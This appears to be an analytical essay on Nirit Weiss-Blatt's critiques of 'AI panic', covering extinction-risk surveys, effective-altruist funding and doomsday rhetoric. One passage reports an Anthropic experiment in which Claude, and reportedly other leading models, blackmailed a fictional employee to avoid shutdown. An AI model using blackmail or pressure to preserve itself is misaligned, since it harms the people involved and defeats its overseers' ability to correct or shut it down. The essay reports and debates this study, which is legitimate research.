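She had gone to USC to complain that reporters were too soft, but she later told Tech'ed Up that "we are clearly over-dystopian". Both complaints could be right if coverage swung from one extreme to the other. But she had no new collection of articles, like the one behind her book, to support the second complaint, and her 2017 data measure how large stories were, not whether reporters were unfair. In the Emerald interview she called the harsher coverage the "Techlash filter", after the Instagram filters that change how a photograph looks. She was talking about cryptocurrency, but she expected reporters to apply the filter to every new technology, and within a year she was using the phrase for their coverage of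 AI.

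## Her turn to AI and the argument over "AI panic"

In her November 2022 article on image generators, Weiss-Blatt worried about harms that were already happening. She expected artists to use the generators for sketching, but developers had trained them on artists' work without asking, and some users were making fake nude pictures of celebrities. When she tried DreamUp, a generator from the art site DeviantArt, its page of recent creations included images of naked teenage girls. She expected realistic fake video within months, thought it could take propaganda "to a whole new level", and concluded that "guardrails are needed now".

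### From image generators to "panic"

She soon turned from the tools to the news about them. Her 2023 Techdirt guide for readers, *Overwhelmed By All The Generative AI Headlines?*, matched current headlines to ten ways of framing AI from a study by Hannes Cools and two colleagues. The most positive was "Gate to Heaven" and the most negative was "Frankenstein's Monster/Pandora's Box", in which AI threatens humanity's existence. She wrote that the media prefer extremes. The research she cited only partly supports this, because two of the most common frames were AI as a "helping hand" and as a source of social progress, which are hopeful but not utopian.

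She also correctly predicted that the panic had yet to peak. Three weeks later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on existential risk from AI, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In June *Time* ran the cover line "The End of Humanity".

In April, in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, she named the people she held responsible. She accused Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, of "AI panic marketing", since a product powerful enough to frighten people also appeals to investors. She was harsher on Tristan Harris, the leading figure in *The Social Dilemma*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who she said made their living from fear itself. Yudkowsky had written that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

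She then listed criteria for an "AI doomer", including making up extinction scenarios, having no evidence for them, and asking frightened people for support and money. A person had to meet every criterion to count as one. The test is hard to use because the first two criteria assume the point in dispute. Readers must already have decided whether Yudkowsky has evidence, for example, before they can apply it to him.

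Twelve days later she attacked *The AI Dilemma*, a talk by Harris and Aza Raskin that was spreading on YouTube. She argued that it repeated the method of *The Social Dilemma* by describing a technology as a monster with godlike power over people and blaming it for harms that have many causes. This comparison connects her AI writing to her work on the techlash. But it concerns rhetoric, and people who exaggerated the dangers of Facebook could still be right about AI.

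She also thought such talk distracted people from real problems, including deepfakes, bias, cybersecurity and a lack of transparency and accountability. The University of Zurich has since reported an experiment on this question. Reading about existential threats made participants more afraid of them, but they remained much more concerned about present problems such as biased decisions and job losses. Readers can therefore worry about both, but the experiment does not show whether editors and legislators can give time to both.

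### The survey of AI researchers

The talk's most alarming statistic was that half of over 700 researchers had put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more. Weiss-Blatt called this false. The figure came from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by AI Impacts, a research project that MIRI sponsored. AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published at the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. It received 738 responses, including partial ones, for a response rate of 17%.

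Weiss-Blatt went through the anonymised answers and found that only 149 people had answered a question about the probability of AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Another 162 had answered a version about humans failing to control AI. Citing the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, she reported that just 81 people had given a probability of 10% or higher.

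The 81 people were exactly half of the 162 who answered one question. Harris had the fraction right but wrongly applied it to 700 people. Weiss-Blatt's objection is to generalising from those 81 people to "half of all AI researchers", as several newspaper and magazine articles had done.

How much the small number matters depends on how the 162 came to answer. Most of the 738 had not refused the question. AI Impacts gave the two versions to different random subsets of respondents, so those who saw each one should resemble the rest. If the 162 were also a random sample of the field, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points:

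1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 162) ≈ 0.077

The true share would then probably lie between 42% and 58%. On a broader question in the same survey, a similar share of respondents (48%) saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

The 83% who never replied are a bigger problem. If only 30% of them would have answered 10% or more, the figure for everyone contacted would be about a third instead of a half, and a larger survey with the same response rate would repeat the error. Zach Stein-Perlman, one of the survey's authors, wrote in the forum thread *2022 AI expert survey results* that he did not think they had data on selection bias and could not think of a good way to measure it. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to a later edition. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she speculated that such surveys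 attract junior researchers and people "keen to have their voices heard".

AI Impacts had tried to limit this bias. The group explains in its *FAQ* that it obscured the topic in the invitation, paid respondents and sent many reminders. Its 2022 questionnaire opened by describing only "a study of progress in artificial intelligence". People who feared extinction therefore had no obvious reason to reply more often than others, although people who enjoy forecasting might have had one.

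The group's 2023 survey was much larger, with 2,778 respondents from six publication venues. AI Impacts says that everyone who finished it answered questions about outcomes as bad as extinction. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance, depending on how the question was worded. Weiss-Blatt had written that it was "not a coincidence" that no peer-reviewed journal had published the 2022 survey. A peer-reviewed journal has since published the 2023 survey.

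The new results also support her criticism of the questions, which she said used vague phrases and gave no time frame. In 2023 a change of wording moved the answer by 13 points, more than the sampling error in the earlier survey. Gizmodo nevertheless reported that scientists say "there's a 5% chance" of AI wiping out humanity, as if they had measured it. The surveys are decent evidence that many machine-learning researchers take the danger seriously, but much weaker evidence of how large it is.

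Weiss-Blatt also objected to the funding. Besides MIRI, she listed several backers linked to effective altruism, and she compared AI Impacts' work on AI safety to research on vaccine safety by the anti-vaccine campaigner Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Sponsors like these are a good reason to check the survey's questions and sample, but the answers came from conference authors, whom the sponsors did not choose.

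### Half a billion dollars, then 1.6 billion

In December 2023, Weiss-Blatt calculated from grant records and public donation databases that effective altruist organisations had put half a billion dollars into work on existential risk from AI since 2014. Most of it came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Weiss-Blatt said she had excluded money for nearer-term problems such as privacy and disinformation.

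A year later her total was $1.6 billion. Much of the increase came from a donation of Shiba Inu cryptocurrency that the Future of Life Institute had converted into $665 million. She also raised her figure for Open Philanthropy from $735 million to about $780 million. Together the two make up roughly $1.45 billion of the total. Adding them gives an idea of the network's wealth but overstates what it had spent, because it combines money Open Philanthropy had granted to others with money the Future of Life Institute had received.

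The $780 million probably includes money for work on risks other than AI. It combines three grant categories: "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", "Global Catastrophic Risks" and "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". Catastrophic risks also include pandemics, but Weiss-Blatt treats the categories as different names for funding AI safety groups. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, an Open Philanthropy employee says that only some of the grants its Global Catastrophic Risks team makes are for AI. Adding up the individual grants would show how much of the money was unrelated to AI.

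Later figures make this less important. *AI safety funder bulletin*, which counts only AI safety grants, lists $400 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025 and forecasts $1 billion for 2026. Her main factual claim, that a few donors fund much of the field and Coefficient Giving gives the most, therefore looks sound. Coefficient Giving argues that the field is still underfunded relative to the size of the risk, and notes that philanthropists spent about $9–15 billion on limiting climate change in 2023.

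She went further in April 2024, when she accused effective altruism's founders of planning "from day one" to recruit people through global poverty and then move them on to AI. She had found some damaging quotations. In 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander, who supports AI safety work, wrote that "we should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". But other quotations are from members complaining about the practice, and a 2019 guide for organisers recommended mentioning a wide range of causes so that newcomers would not feel misled. William MacAskill's remarks from 2012 describe people changing their minds after hearing the arguments, not a plan to deceive them.

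### What the money can show

Her totals reached their largest audience in November 2025, when Trump's adviser David Sacks used them to attack what he called a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg reported that Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents and 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson replied that AI has "enormous potential" but poses unprecedented risks, "a view shared by leaders across the political spectrum".

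Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a newsletter on effective altruism, told Roytburg that the network was "more fragmented and less sinister" than Weiss-Blatt and Sacks suggested. He added that rich people's agreement that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". He is right on the second point. Funding can explain why a claim is widely heard, why some researchers have jobs and others do not, and whose proposals reach legislators, but judging whether the claim is true still requires examining the arguments for it. If funding were enough to discredit a claim, it would discredit the other side too, since Meta, OpenAI and technology investors allied with Trump have backed political groups that campaign against "doomers".

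There is good evidence that money buys attention for AI safety campaigns. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, all the videos on the British campaign group ControlAI's channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects to make content about AI safety.

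Warnings of extinction can attract attention without persuading people, however. The newspaper also reports research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety, which found that the public ranks existential risk last among its concerns about AI. Weiss-Blatt herself publicised a similar result in an issue of AI Panic headed "The Public Isn't Concerned or Mobilized by AI Doomsday Warnings", which Reletter listed in the spring of 2026. If these results are right, such warnings are a poor explanation for the distrust that Sacks had used her research to explain. Adelstein's explanation, that people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, fits better.

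### Radicalisation and Stop AI

Weiss-Blatt also warns that predictions of imminent extinction could lead someone to violence. In December 2024 she asked on Twitter whether Stop AI, a small protest group in the San Francisco area, was "creating the next Unabomber". In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over threats from one of the group's founders. Stop AI said that he had assaulted a member and renounced nonviolence, and that it had expelled him and alerted the police. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, and she wrote about the suspect's messages to another protest group. These cases justify her concern, but they cannot show how much the rhetoric contributed. By her own account, Stop AI was poor and outside the funded network, so donor money does not explain its beliefs.

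### *The AI Doc* and false balance

In April 2026 she reviewed *The AI Doc*, a documentary in which the director Daniel Roher, about to become a father, asks AI's leading supporters and critics what to expect. Weiss-Blatt accused the film of false balance, meaning that it gave a weak case equal standing with a strong one. As an example, she cited its placing the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li alongside Yudkowsky, whom she called "an author of a Harry Potter fanfic". The charge holds only if the evidence overwhelmingly favours one side, which she would first have to show in the case of extinction, since the surveys found researchers divided on it.

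Her corrections of particular claims are more useful, although they vary in quality. In an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, its model Claude blackmailed a fictional employee. Jeffrey Ladish, a researcher who studies how AI can evade human control, says in the film that Claude "learned to do that on its own". Weiss-Blatt replied that the claim had been "debunked", because the researchers had put the model under strong pressure and tried hundreds of prompts. Viewers should have heard about those conditions, but the forum thread *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?* includes a fuller statement by Aengus Lynch, one of the researchers, who was shocked that prompts developed on Claude also produced blackmail in every other leading model he tried.

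Her suspicion about the experiment's purpose has better support. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the point was to have results "visceral enough to land with people", especially policymakers.

She also rejected the campaigner Connor Leahy's claim that selling a sandwich involves more regulation than developing AI, pointing out that consumer protection, privacy and civil rights laws already apply to AI. But most of those laws govern how companies use AI systems, and Leahy was talking about how companies build them. Her case was stronger on data centres' water use, where the journalist Karen Hao had corrected a book's key figure, which was wrong by a factor of 4,500.

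### The backlash she expected

At the end of 2023 Weiss-Blatt wrote that the campaign about existential risk "may backfire" the following year, and hoped for "a more significant reckoning". In December 2024 she concluded that the panic had "reached a peak and then fell down". One of her examples was SB 1047, a California AI safety bill supported by groups that effective altruists backed. Academics and start-ups campaigned against it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. She also cited Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the EU's AI Act and regretted that it might have set the bar too high. She added that the incoming Trump administration seemed less willing to listen to warnings of doom.

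This was a reasonable account of policy in 2024, but public concern had not peaked. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Two months later Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AI Safety Newsletter* that the midterm elections had favoured candidates who supported AI regulation. Both work for the Center for AI Safety, which wants such regulation.

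Many people dismissed Hubinger's comment as a blunder or as fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's public share sale. Weiss-Blatt had also explained Altman's warnings in 2023 as fear marketing, but that doesn't explain this case well, because the alarm began with an employee who quit. Axios also points to rapid advances over the previous year in AI's autonomy, hacking ability and usefulness for AI research, which an explanation based on donors and sensational headlines leaves out. Still, Americans had already been turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centres, so this surge of alarm does not show that fear of extinction drives most of their distrust.

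The latest issues of AI Panic that Reletter lists are from the spring of 2026, before Coxon resigned. In one, Weiss-Blatt reviewed ten studies of media coverage and argued that they had missed the organised use of online creators. In another, "The Weak Foundations of AI Doomsday", she discussed a review of 81 papers on existential risk from AI and the unstated assumptions behind their arguments, which can't be tested with her funding totals.
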